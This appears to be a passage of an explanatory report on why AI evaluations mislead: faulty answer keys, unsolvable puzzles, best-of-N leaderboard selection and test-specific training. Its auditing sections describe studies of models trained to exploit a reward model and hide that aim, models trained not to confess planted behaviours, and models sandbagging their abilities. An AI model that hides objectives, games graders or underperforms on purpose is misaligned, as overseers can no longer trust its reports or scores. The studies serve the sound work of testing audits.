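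The reviewers accepted 668 questions (27% of the exam) unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The share of sound questions could be higher than 27%. Some revisions changed only the worked solution, which has no effect on scores. Many of the uncertain questions are in engineering and the humanities, where the reviewers often couldn't establish whether an answer was right. They also required positive evidence before accepting a question, so a sound question could end up in the uncertain group.

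They then tested models on the text-only questions before and after the corrections. "Edited questions" in the table are those whose wording or answer changed.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Edited questions, original | Edited questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 48% | 19% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 47% | 20% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 43% | 14% | 52% |
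| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 39% | 14% | 48% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30% | 38% | 14% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 36% | 8% | 47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20% | 29% | 8% | 43% |

Zhai and colleagues report average gains of 7 to 10 points overall and 30 to 40 points on the erroneous questions. Since the unedited questions should contribute no gain, dividing the overall gain by the gain on erroneous questions gives roughly the share of the test they edited. For five of the seven models, this share is 26%. That is well above the 15.4% that Phan and colleagues reported, but it isn't the rate of wrong keys, because some edits only repaired notation or wording.

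The edited questions accounted for about a third of GPT-5.2's apparent failures on the original exam. Correcting them reduced its total failures by only about 15%, because it still got nearly half of the corrected versions wrong. The models' ranking on the whole exam didn't change, but some gaps narrowed, and Gemini's lead over GPT-5.2 fell from about seven points to five. On the edited questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first.

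Most of the models did better on the corrected questions than on the rest of the exam. GPT-5.2, for example, scored about 52% on the corrected questions and about 40% on the rest. The filter may explain this. A sound question had to be hard to pass the filter, but an easy one could pass if its answer key was wrong. Correcting the key then made it a question that models could easily get right.

One of their examples that fits this explanation is about speculative decoding, in which one AI model drafts text and another decides whether to accept it. The question was what acceptance rate to expect when the same model does both jobs. The algorithm gives a rate of exactly 1, but the original answer key gave less than 1, because small differences in how graphics chips do the arithmetic can change the outcome. A model that applied the algorithm correctly would be marked wrong, and the question would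 look hard.

The scores may also be high because the reviewers used AI models to help find errors and propose corrections, which could have pulled the new keys towards answers that such models tend to give. Zhai and colleagues treated the models' answers only as supporting evidence and left the final decisions to human experts. To find out how much of the gain comes from better keys, an evaluator would still need experts who hadn't seen any model's answers.

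The reviewers also work for Alibaba, some of them on its Qwen team, which develops some of the models they tested. The results don't obviously favour Qwen, whose overall gain was in the middle of the range. But the table lists identical original scores for Qwen3-Max-Thinking and Claude Opus 4.5 on both sets of questions, while the paper's text implies slightly different ones, so at least one entry may be a copying error. Zhai and colleagues have published the corrected questions, so others can check their decisions.

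Wrong keys also affected calibration error, which measures the mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Phan and colleagues had asked models how confident they were in each answer, and treated confident wrong answers as a sign that the models were making things up. On the edited questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 after the corrections, so some of its apparent overconfidence was justified confidence in answers that were wrongly marked incorrect. Wrong keys can't explain most of the overconfidence that Phan and colleagues found at the exam's release, when the best model they tested got only 13.4% of the text-only questions right.

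Faulty questions make up a larger share of failures as scores rise. o1 scored 8.0% at release. In May 2026, LLM Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard put Claude Mythos Preview first with 64.7%. If 15.4% of the answer keys are wrong and no model matches them, those questions account for 17% of o1's failures but 44% of Mythos Preview's. A perfect system would then score 84.6%, so Mythos Preview would have about 20 points left to gain rather than 35.

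By late October 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, listed the original exam among the legacy evaluations in its *Intelligence Benchmarking* methodology. Its current index uses HLE-Diamond, which its *AI Model Evaluations* page describes as a refined and updated set of 1,000 questions, split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. Scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable because the selection of questions has changed.

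### Puzzles with no solution

If a task is impossible, even a perfect judge will record a failure. This happened in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a widely discussed study from Apple. It tested reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, on four kinds of puzzle. The researchers made each puzzle larger in steps and used a program to check every move. Accuracy eventually fell to nearly zero on all four, and they concluded that the models had fundamental limits.

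One of the puzzles was River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there. The boat held two people in puzzles with two or three pairs, and three people in larger ones.

With three seats and six or more pairs, the puzzle has no solution. Efimova (2018), in *River Crossing Problems*, proved this for the older puzzle of missionaries and cannibals, in which cannibals must never outnumber missionaries wherever there are any missionaries. Her smaller case, with four of each and a two-seat boat, shows how such a proof can work. The legal moves connect the 26 permitted arrangements into separate groups. The starting arrangement is in one group of 11 and the finish is in another, so no sequence of moves connects them.

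The result also applies to Apple's puzzle. If actors outnumber agents on a bank with at least one agent, some actor is there without their own agent, which breaks the rule. Every legal arrangement of actors and agents is therefore also legal for cannibals and missionaries, so a solution to Apple's version would also solve the older puzzle.

These impossible puzzles were especially misleading because every puzzle with six or more pairs was faulty. Wrong answer keys in a large exam may lower scores throughout, but here a perfect solver would score 100% at five pairs and 0% at six. On a graph of accuracy against puzzle size, that drop looks the same as a sudden collapse in reasoning.

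Shojaee and colleagues later removed the puzzles with six or more pairs, explaining that the "puzzle dynamics shift considerably" at that size because the best boat then has four seats. This understates the problem, since the boat they had used made those puzzles impossible to solve. But impossible puzzles can't explain all the failures. They also replied that most of their models had already collapsed at three pairs, where a solution exists and takes only 11 crossings.

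Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the experiment using only solvable puzzles. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro ten attempts at each puzzle, with up to 100 pairs and boats of two to four seats. It had little trouble with the two-seat puzzles and reliably solved the one with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat. It struggled most with four and especially five pairs in a three-seat boat.

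The success with 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds, because the model hardly has to search for a solution. With four seats, two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back. Repeating this moves everyone across in 197 crossings without separating anyone from their agent, so the main demand on the model is keeping a long list in order. Puzzles with five pairs and three seats are much shorter but leave far less room for error. An evaluator who measures difficulty by the number of pairs would rank the two puzzles in the wrong order.

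The replication also used a different model, so it shows that not all reasoning models of that period failed at three pairs, but not that the models Apple tested would have done well on solvable puzzles. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues make an error too. They say that puzzles with more than five pairs and a three-seat boat have more solutions, but by the rule they give earlier in the paper, these puzzles have none.

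### The failures that remained

Tower of Hanoi was the other disputed puzzle. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. It is solvable at every size, but *n* disks need at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The accuracy of the models Apple tested began to collapse at seven or eight disks.

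Some critics argued that the models had run out of room to write their answers. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) calculated how many tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes, a full answer would need. Its first version contained an error, because the text assumed five tokens per move while the formulas used ten. Shojaee and colleagues accepted part of the concern and dropped puzzles with more than 12 disks. But they found that the models made mistakes long before space ran out. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came at around move 40 of 255.

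To test the same explanation, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had already reached. It still failed consistently from about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and had trouble from four disks, often making legal moves back and forth without progress. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (October 2025) used Hanoi because every size has a solution. It gave the models 30,000 tokens, and none of their answers ran out of space. Limited space therefore wasn't the main reason for failure in these later tests.

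Another objection concerns the rule for passing, which required every move to be legal. A model that makes each move correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, will solve the five-disk puzzle in 73% of attempts but the eight-disk puzzle in only 8%. Its accuracy appears to collapse even though its skill at each move hasn't changed. The early mistakes are consistent with this explanation, because a small, constant chance of error usually produces the first mistake early in a long solution.

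Shojaee and colleagues answered a related criticism by removing the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of words. The model then solved none of the eight-disk puzzles, compared with 18.2% with randomness. This shows that randomness didn't cause the collapse, but a model can still make occasional mistakes without it. Better evidence against a constant error rate is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, but after move 100 with ten.

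The Hanoi failures were therefore real, although their cause is less clear than Apple's title suggests. A rule requiring the challenger to prove that each puzzle is solvable would have excluded the larger River Crossing puzzles and kept all the Hanoi ones. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of Apple's puzzles on the leading models of late 2026. The results above come from models available in 2025, so they don't show whether today's models still fail at eight disks.

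## How can a friendly or lax challenger make a weak system pass?

A challenger who wants a weak system to pass can leave the test items unchanged, test many versions of the system, and publish only the best result. Or they can search for failures in a way that is unlikely to find any. A tester with no bad intent may also find no failures because they lack time or skill.

### The best of several scores

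Suppose a chatbot answers 80% of questions correctly in the long run, and the pass mark is 85%. On a test of 200 random questions, it has about a 4% chance of passing by luck. If its developer submits ten equally good versions and each gets its own 200 questions, the chance that at least one passes is about 36%. The developer can then truthfully publish the passing score, even though that version is no better than the other nine.

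If the scores vary independently around the same mean and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the expected excess of the best one depends only on how many there are and how much they vary:

| Number of scores | Expected excess of the best score over the mean |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 standard deviations |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 50 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

For the chatbot, one standard deviation is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 points, so the best of ten scores will average about 84%. Going from ten versions to 100 adds less than three points. A longer test reduces the problem, because quadrupling the number of questions halves the standard deviation and therefore the expected excess.

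The best of *N* scores is too high on average, even if the scores don't follow a bell curve. Let *F*(*x*) be the chance that a single score is *x* or lower. The chance that all *N* independent scores are *x* or lower is *F*(*x*)^*N*, which is smaller than *F*(*x*) unless *F*(*x*) is 0 or 1. For any other *x*, the best score is therefore more likely than a single score to exceed *x*. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) used this argument in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critique of one of the best-known rankings of AI models.

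### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its operator, LMArena (now called Arena), turns the votes into scores. A model that scores *d* points more than another should win 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their contests, ignoring ties. It should therefore win 64% of the time with a 100-point lead and 51% with a 10-point lead.

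LMArena let companies test unreleased models under code names and see the results privately. To find out who was doing this, Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 contests between January and March 2025 and asked each model which organization had made it. They identified 27 private models from Meta, ten from Google and seven from Amazon on the main leaderboard, and 16 more from Meta on a leaderboard for models that interpret images. They found no private models from academic labs.

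These counts don't prove that Meta published the best of 27 scores, because the researchers couldn't see the private results. Many of the researchers also worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. But private testing was common by LMArena's own account. LMArena's *two year celebration* counted more than 300 tests of unreleased models, alongside more than 400 public models.

Singh and colleagues simulated how much a company could gain by choosing among private variants. One summary in their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, but the main text and appendix give about 50 points from 20. By the table above, the variants' scores would need a standard deviation of 65 points to produce the first gain, but only 27 to produce the second.

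They also submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about ±20 points, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. That 38-point gap is a little more than twice its standard error, so it probably reflects some real difference.

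LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the 100-point figure came from an arbitrary choice of variance. It estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and pointed out that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped. It also said that any company could test as many variants as the site had room for, under a policy that had been public since March 2024.

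The two sides roughly agree about identical models. The researchers' formula gives a standard deviation of about 6.3 points for a score based on 3,000 votes, so the best of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high. Their own figure is 17.7 because they used an approximation that overestimates this effect.

They disagree mainly about variants that really differ. *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's technical note on the simulation, argues that the simulation mixes the effect of choosing a better model with the effect of choosing a lucky score. In one of the researchers' examples, the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and voting adds the same 6.3 points of noise. The best of 50 variants would then score about 47 points above the average variant. Only about four of those points would be luck, and the other 43 or so would be a real advantage in winning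 votes.

LMArena is therefore right that most of such a gain isn't an error in the published score, but the ranking can still mislead anyone who uses it to compare companies. If a company's variants average 1,200 points and it publishes the best of 20 at 1,250, it will rank above a rival whose only submission scored 1,230. A customer may reasonably prefer the 1,250 model, but the ranking doesn't show that its maker usually builds better ones. Software developer Simon Willison made a related complaint in a blog post, writing that LMArena's first public reply didn't address cherry-picking, which rewards companies for gaming the system and hides how well they are really doing.

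A company can also earn a score with one model and release another. The version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena's leaderboard was an experimental model that Meta had customised to appeal to human voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena then added the publicly available version to the site.

### What the new rules fix

According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, on 18 September 2025 Arena began marking a released model's score as "preliminary" if the model had gone through anonymous testing. The label stays until enough new votes arrive. New votes only gradually dilute the excess from a lucky start. If Arena combines 3,000 old votes with 2,000 new ones, three-fifths of the excess will remain, or about nine of the original 14 points for the best of 50 identical models.

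Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, its policy in late 2026, also requires a company that wants an early public score to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released model differs from the one scored, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard. This rule addresses the problem that Llama 4 raised.

The policy still lets companies test several private variants, see the results and withdraw any they don't like. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to limit each company to, say, three variants at a time. Readers who don't know how many variants a company tested can't use the table above to correct its score, even roughly.

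### Training for a known test

Private tests also give companies data. LMArena promised them, in an earlier version of its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, up to 20% of the votes from tests of their unreleased models. Singh and colleagues studied how useful such data could be by training three versions of a small Cohere model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Chatbot Arena. They compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 requests from the site.

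| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Wins against Llama on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The share of wins more than doubled, while general knowledge didn't improve. LMArena objected that an AI judge had marked the answers to a fixed set of questions, so the experiment didn't measure gains on the live site. But the experiment still shows that training for one kind of test can greatly raise the score on that test without raising the score on another.

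A developer who knows which tasks a test covers can help a weak system pass without seeing the questions. Suppose a model needs to be good at ten equally important tasks, but a public test covers only two. The first week of work on a task raises the model's score on it by ten points, the second by eight, then six, four and two. A developer with ten weeks could spend one on each task and raise every score by ten points. Spending five weeks on each tested task instead would raise the public score by 30 points, but the average across all ten tasks would rise by only six.

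In *Strategic Evaluation*, a paper for the NeurIPS 2026 conference, Truong, Wang and colleagues analyse this problem as a game. They prove that whenever an evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks that leaves some out, the developer's best choice will in some circumstances differ from the best one for society. They propose that the evaluator instead draw a task at random after the developer has finished training. In the example, working on two tasks would then earn an expected six points, while working on all ten would earn ten.

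The remedy can encourage work on tasks that the evaluator has never thought of, as long as the developer believes they might come up. But a developer who correctly guesses that the evaluator knows only two of the ten tasks still has no reason to work on the other eight. Truong and colleagues prove that the loss to society is at most 4*B* × TV. *B* is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any one task, and TV measures how far the developer's beliefs about the test are from the tasks' true importance (0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap). The loss can never exceed *B*, so the guarantee is useful only if TV is below 0.25.

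Repeated tests also reveal what the evaluator tends to ask. Drawing more tasks each time makes the score less noisy but reveals more. For an evaluator who never updates the tests, Truong and colleagues bound the loss by 4*Bm*/(*m* + *M*), where *m* is the number of tasks revealed and *M* is the total number. With 400 tasks, the guarantee becomes useless after about 133 have been revealed, which takes 13 rounds at ten tasks per round or 133 rounds at one.

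They tested the idea on simulated developers, using 400 tasks based on a real benchmark. The tasks drew on eight skills, but the evaluator knew only the 90 tasks that used just four of them. Random testing led well-informed developers close to the best possible result, while publishing the known tasks did not. In repeated tests, performance recovered if the evaluator kept looking for missing skills and adding them. It is unknown whether real companies would respond the same way, and outsiders can't easily check private tests.

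### Finding no failures in a random sample

Some evaluations look for failures and find none. If a system fails on a share *p* of inputs, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent random trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence. This rate is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

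If a system passes 300 trials without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 1%. If it passes 3,000, the rate is probably below 0.1%. A service that handles ten million conversations a day could pass the larger test and still fail 10,000 times a day. To show that failures are rarer than one in a million, an evaluator would need about three million trials without a failure.

The rule assumes that the trials are a random sample of the cases the evaluator cares about, and that they are independent. Three hundred rewordings of one question are closer to one trial than to 300. The rule also assumes the judge notices every failure. If the judge catches only 60% of failures, the limit rises from 3/*n* to 5/*n*, so 300 apparently clean trials rule out only failure rates above about 1.7%.

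### Finding no failures in a directed search

Red teamers and auditors look where they expect trouble instead of sampling at random. This can make their search much more powerful than random testing, or much weaker if they look in the wrong place. We can't use the 3/*n* rule to determine which. For example, ten thousand failed attempts to make a chatbot swear are no evidence that it doesn't invent legal citations.

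The value of a clean result depends on how likely the search was to find a fault. Suppose there is an even chance that a system has a serious fault, and the testers never report one that isn't there. If they would find a real fault 90% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance that it exists from 50% to 9%. If they would find it only 10% of the time, the chance falls to 47%, so the search has achieved almost nothing. In general, if *q* is the chance of a fault before the search and *d* is the chance of finding it, the chance of a fault after a clean result is

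*q*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *qd*).

A friendly challenger can keep *d* low by giving testers little time, few attempts or limited access, or by hiring testers who hope to be hired again. If the report gives only the result "no serious problems found", readers can't tell whether *d* was 10% or 90%.

### Assay sensitivity in drug trials

Drug regulators face the same problem when a company compares a new drug with an established one and finds no difference. Both drugs may work, or the trial may have been unable to detect an effect. Such a trial needs to be able to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. *ICH E10*, a guideline that regulators and the drug industry agreed on in 2000, calls this ability *assay sensitivity*.

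For example, suppose an established painkiller lowers pain by 20 points and a dummy pill lowers it by ten, and regulators will accept a new drug if it appears no more than six points worse than the established one. A new drug with no effect of its own should fail, because it is ten points worse. But if half the patients in both groups don't take their tablets, the average fall in pain is 15 points with the established drug and ten with the new one, so the useless drug passes with a gap of five points. Careless work helps the company here, although it usually hurts a company trying to show that its new drug is better.

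The best check is to include a third group that takes the dummy pill. If the established drug clearly beats the dummy pill, the trial could detect a real effect. If it doesn't, the trial has failed and we learn little about the new drug. Without that group, the company has to rely on evidence that similar trials have reliably detected the established drug's effect, and it has to run its own trial in a similar way. *ICH E10* warns that past trials are often an unreliable guide for conditions such as depression and seasonal allergies, where trials of effective drugs regularly fail to show a benefit.

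### Planted faults

An evaluator can test a search for failures in a similar way by planting faults. Someone outside the testing team puts known faults into some copies of a system and leaves the others unchanged. The testers examine the copies without knowing which are which. The share of planted faults they find is an estimate of *d*, and the share of clean copies they report as faulty is their false alarm rate.

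Measuring *d* precisely takes many planted faults. If testers find ten out of ten, their true detection rate could still be as low as 74%, by the same calculation that leads to the 3/*n* rule.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025), a team led by Anthropic researchers trained a language model to seek high marks from a reward model, a program that grades answers during training, even by exploiting the grader's mistakes. They also trained it to hide this aim. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model messages, while the successful teams could also inspect its internal workings and training data.

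The result shows that skilled people with enough access can find a hidden objective, but it involved only one fault. Even if the four teams were a random sample of auditors, their three successes would be compatible with a true success rate from about 19% to 99%. The same people can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

To make such tests repeatable, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator and planted 14 behaviours in models. Some are obvious, such as constant flattery, while others appear only in certain situations, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training a model either on example conversations or on documents describing the behaviour. They then used two methods to train the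 models not to confess, which gave 56 models.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The table gives the success rates for some of the tools.

| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus changes to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |
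| Chat, plus transcripts from Petri, another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus many answers whose opening words a helper model had chosen | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus many messages that the model wrote in the role of the user | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many continuations of plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a system has a particular fault, and testers never raise false alarms. If testers would detect the fault 35.5% of the time and they find nothing, there is still a 39% chance that it exists. With the best set of tools, the chance is still 30%.

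An extra tool can also make a search worse. The changes meant to encourage honesty often led models to admit to faults they didn't have, so the investigator wasted time on false leads. The investigator also neglected good tools. When it had to write its own text for the models to continue, it never did so in two-thirds of the runs. A list of an auditor's tools is therefore poor evidence of how thorough the audit was.

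The averages combine very different results for different faults. Using chat alone, the investigator found one model's bias against AI regulation in only one of 16 runs, but it found the bias in 15 of 16 with each of two of the best tools. Also using chat alone, it found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to agree with mistaken users in only 17 of 64. A clean result from the same search is therefore strong evidence against some faults and weak evidence against others.

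The investigator's success also depended on how the researchers planted the faults. Averaged across tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The best tool overall reached 86.6% on the easiest group, but on the hardest, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. A friendly challenger could therefore plant only the easy kind of fault, use the best tool, and truthfully report a detection rate of 87%.

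Even the lower rates may be too high for a real audit. The investigator knew that every model had a planted behaviour, and it had ten guesses. A real auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and may lose credibility after nine wrong accusations. But models stronger than Haiku are now available and might do better.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) also included innocent models. In this exercise, led by the UK AI Security Institute, testers had to identify which of five models were hiding some of their ability. They classified only one correctly, missing a guilty model and accusing all three innocent ones. With more time and more powerful methods, they got two right. Five models are too few to estimate a reliable error rate, but the false accusations show a weakness that a test using only faulty models would miss.

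### Are planted faults easier to find than natural ones?

A detection rate measured on planted faults applies to natural ones only if both are equally hard to find. Suppose an evaluator plants 20 faults, and testers find ten of them along with six natural ones. If the testers also found half of the natural faults, the system had about 12, and six remain. But if natural faults were half as likely to be found as planted ones, the system had about 24, and 18 remain.

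There are good reasons to think that planted faults are often easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that training a model to have one specific behaviour changes a small part of its internal workings, which may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops gradually during ordinary training. The training material can also make the fault easier to detect. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes models that learned false facts from artificial documents. Asking these models whether they had any "surprising beliefs" was effective at exposing the false facts, because the documents had often described them as surprising. A tester who relied on this question would do well on such models, but probably not on a model that had learned a false belief another way.

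Planted faults can also be harder to find. Taylor and colleagues point out that the people who built their models were trying to fool the testers, so the models may have been harder to catch than ones that learned to hide their abilities by accident. Since nobody knows which planted faults most resemble those in future systems, Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing auditing tools on models trained in many different ways.

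## How much does it matter who picks the testers?

Two testers can examine the same system under the same instructions and report different results, because one is more skilled, more careful or more eager to please whoever hired them. The best evidence on how much it matters who picks the tester comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers changed how factories got their auditors and had other people repeat the measurements.

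### Pollution audits in Gujarat

From 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat had to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water emissions, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) argues that this gave auditors a reason to build a reputation for leniency. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

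The rules let the regulator disqualify auditors who filed false reports, and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the regulator thought the reports too inaccurate to use and hardly reviewed them.

The experiment covered all 473 plants of the relevant type around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers left 240 of them, chosen at random, under the usual system. For the other 233, they made four changes:

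- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A common fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fund paid 52,500 rupees per audit to the most accurate half of the auditors, 40,000 to the next quarter and 35,000 to the least accurate quarter.

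Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants audited under the usual system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors had also reported 73% of readings as just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, while the colleges found 19% in that range.

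Many auditors probably made up figures that would attract no attention. Plants knew when the auditor was coming, so some may have run their pollution controls harder that day, which would explain some low readings. But that would also have produced more very low readings, and the auditors reported fewer of those than the colleges did.

Across all pollutants, the colleges found 56% of readings within the limits at plants under the usual system, while auditors reported about 85%. This 29-point gap is the net rate of false compliance. Under the new system it shrank by 23 points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, and 39% of the auditors' particle readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings. About 30% of plants filed no report in any one year, so the plants that did file might have been unusual. When the researchers reweighted the data to allow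 for this, the estimated fall was 19 points.

Nine of 42 audit firms worked under both systems in the first year, and 15 of 34 did in the second. Duflo and colleagues found that these firms reported higher pollution at plants under the new system than at plants that had hired them directly, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, and the dirtiest plants had improved the most. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits, so these plants had the most to lose from an accurate report.

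The experiment can't show how much of this came from random assignment, because all the plants in the new system got the whole package, including auditors who earned nearly twice the usual fee. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor chosen by lot will still skip measurements if the fee doesn't cover them, and a well-paid auditor can still take a bribe if nobody checks the work. Checks do little if auditors win their next contract by being known as lenient. The researchers have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself in the second year.

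### Turing's comparison

The result of a Turing test depends on the tester's skill, even if everyone is honest, because the tester has to work out through conversation which hidden party is a machine. By contrast, two honest auditors with the same equipment should get about the same reading from the same chimney.

The British mathematician Alan Turing introduced the idea in 1950 with a party game. An interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman, who both claim to be the woman, and has to decide which of them is. Turing then replaced the man with a computer and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. This compares the computer with a human impostor, which partly allows for the interrogator's skill, since careless interrogators will make more mistakes in both games.

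Few modern trials include both games. Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025) ran both in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, using the game between a man and a woman as the benchmark and setting no time limit on the computer's game. Interrogators identified the computer, GPT-4 Turbo, 97% of the time, and only one participant got it wrong. The researchers concluded that claims of language models passing the Turing test were premature.

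*Who are you?* (2026) makes a similar comparison on a harder task, in which the impostor pretends to be one particular person. A friend of that person fooled the testers in 13 of 30 rounds (43%), and an AI system fooled them in 7 of 20 (35%). With so few rounds, the difference could easily be chance.

Other trials replace the human impostor with a fixed pass mark, and the choice of mark can decide the result. Some researchers pass a machine if testers identify it no more than about 70% of the time. Others pass it only if testers do no better than chance, which is 50% when they choose between a person and a machine. A machine that fools testers 36% of the time, and so is identified 64% of the time, passes under the first rule and fails under the second.

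### One hidden party or two

A tester can question one hidden party and decide whether it is human, or question a person and a machine side by side and decide which is which. *Testing Turing's parallel-paired Imitation Game* traces the side-by-side version to Turing's 1950 paper and the one-to-one version to a radio broadcast two years later. The 2008 Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots, used one-to-one tests in its preliminary phase and side-by-side tests in its final.

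The result of a one-to-one test depends heavily on how suspicious the tester is. A tester who believes every partner is human will pass every machine. In a side-by-side test, the same tester has to call one of the two partners a machine, and would pass about half the machines by guessing.

Side-by-side questioning also helps testers who have some skill. Suppose the tester's impression of how human each hidden party seems follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and people score *d* higher than machines on average. If half the hidden parties are machines, a tester who judges them one at a time can be right at most Φ(*d*/2) of the time, where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*. A tester who questions one of each and picks the one that seems more human is right Φ(*d*/√2) of the time. With *d* = 1, accuracy rises from 69% to 76%. The gain could be smaller in practice,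 because a tester with two conversations has less time for each.

In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) used five-minute, one-to-one conversations. Testers judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, less often than they judged real people to be human. They judged ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to be human 22% of the time. Scoring above 50% does not by itself amount to a pass here, because testers could call everyone human or everyone a machine.

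Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, had online workers test the same small Llama model in a simple and an enhanced version of the Turing test. The simple version was a two-minute chat with one partner. The enhanced version was a five-minute, side-by-side chat in which both the tester and the hidden human could double their pay if the tester was right. The testers also had to pass a short quiz on the instructions. When the model had instructions to behave like a person, the testers' accuracy rose from 44% (18 of 41) in the simple version to 71% (22 of 31) in the enhanced one. Without those instructions, it rose from 68% to 93%.

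These gains are much larger than the seven points in the example, but the researchers changed the format, time, pay and instructions all at once. Another problem is that every partner in the simple version was an AI, so a tester who always answered "AI" would have scored 100%. The 44% and 68% therefore partly measure how suspicious the testers were.

### The same models with different testers

Jones and Bergen ran the best-known side-by-side trials, reported in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). They recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and, separately, 158 workers from Prolific, a site that supplies paid research participants. Each person played four games as the tester and four as the hidden human, and each game lasted up to five minutes.

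The researchers gave some models a minimal prompt, which gave background on the game and told them to convince the tester that they were human. A longer persona prompt also told the model to act like an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. The researchers later ran a 15-minute version with 205 Prolific workers, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. The table shows how often testers picked the machine as the human.

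| Machine and prompt | Students, 5 minutes | Online workers, 5 minutes | Online workers, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | not tested |
| GPT-5, persona | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal | 28% | 42% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 405B, minimal | 26% | 47% | not tested |
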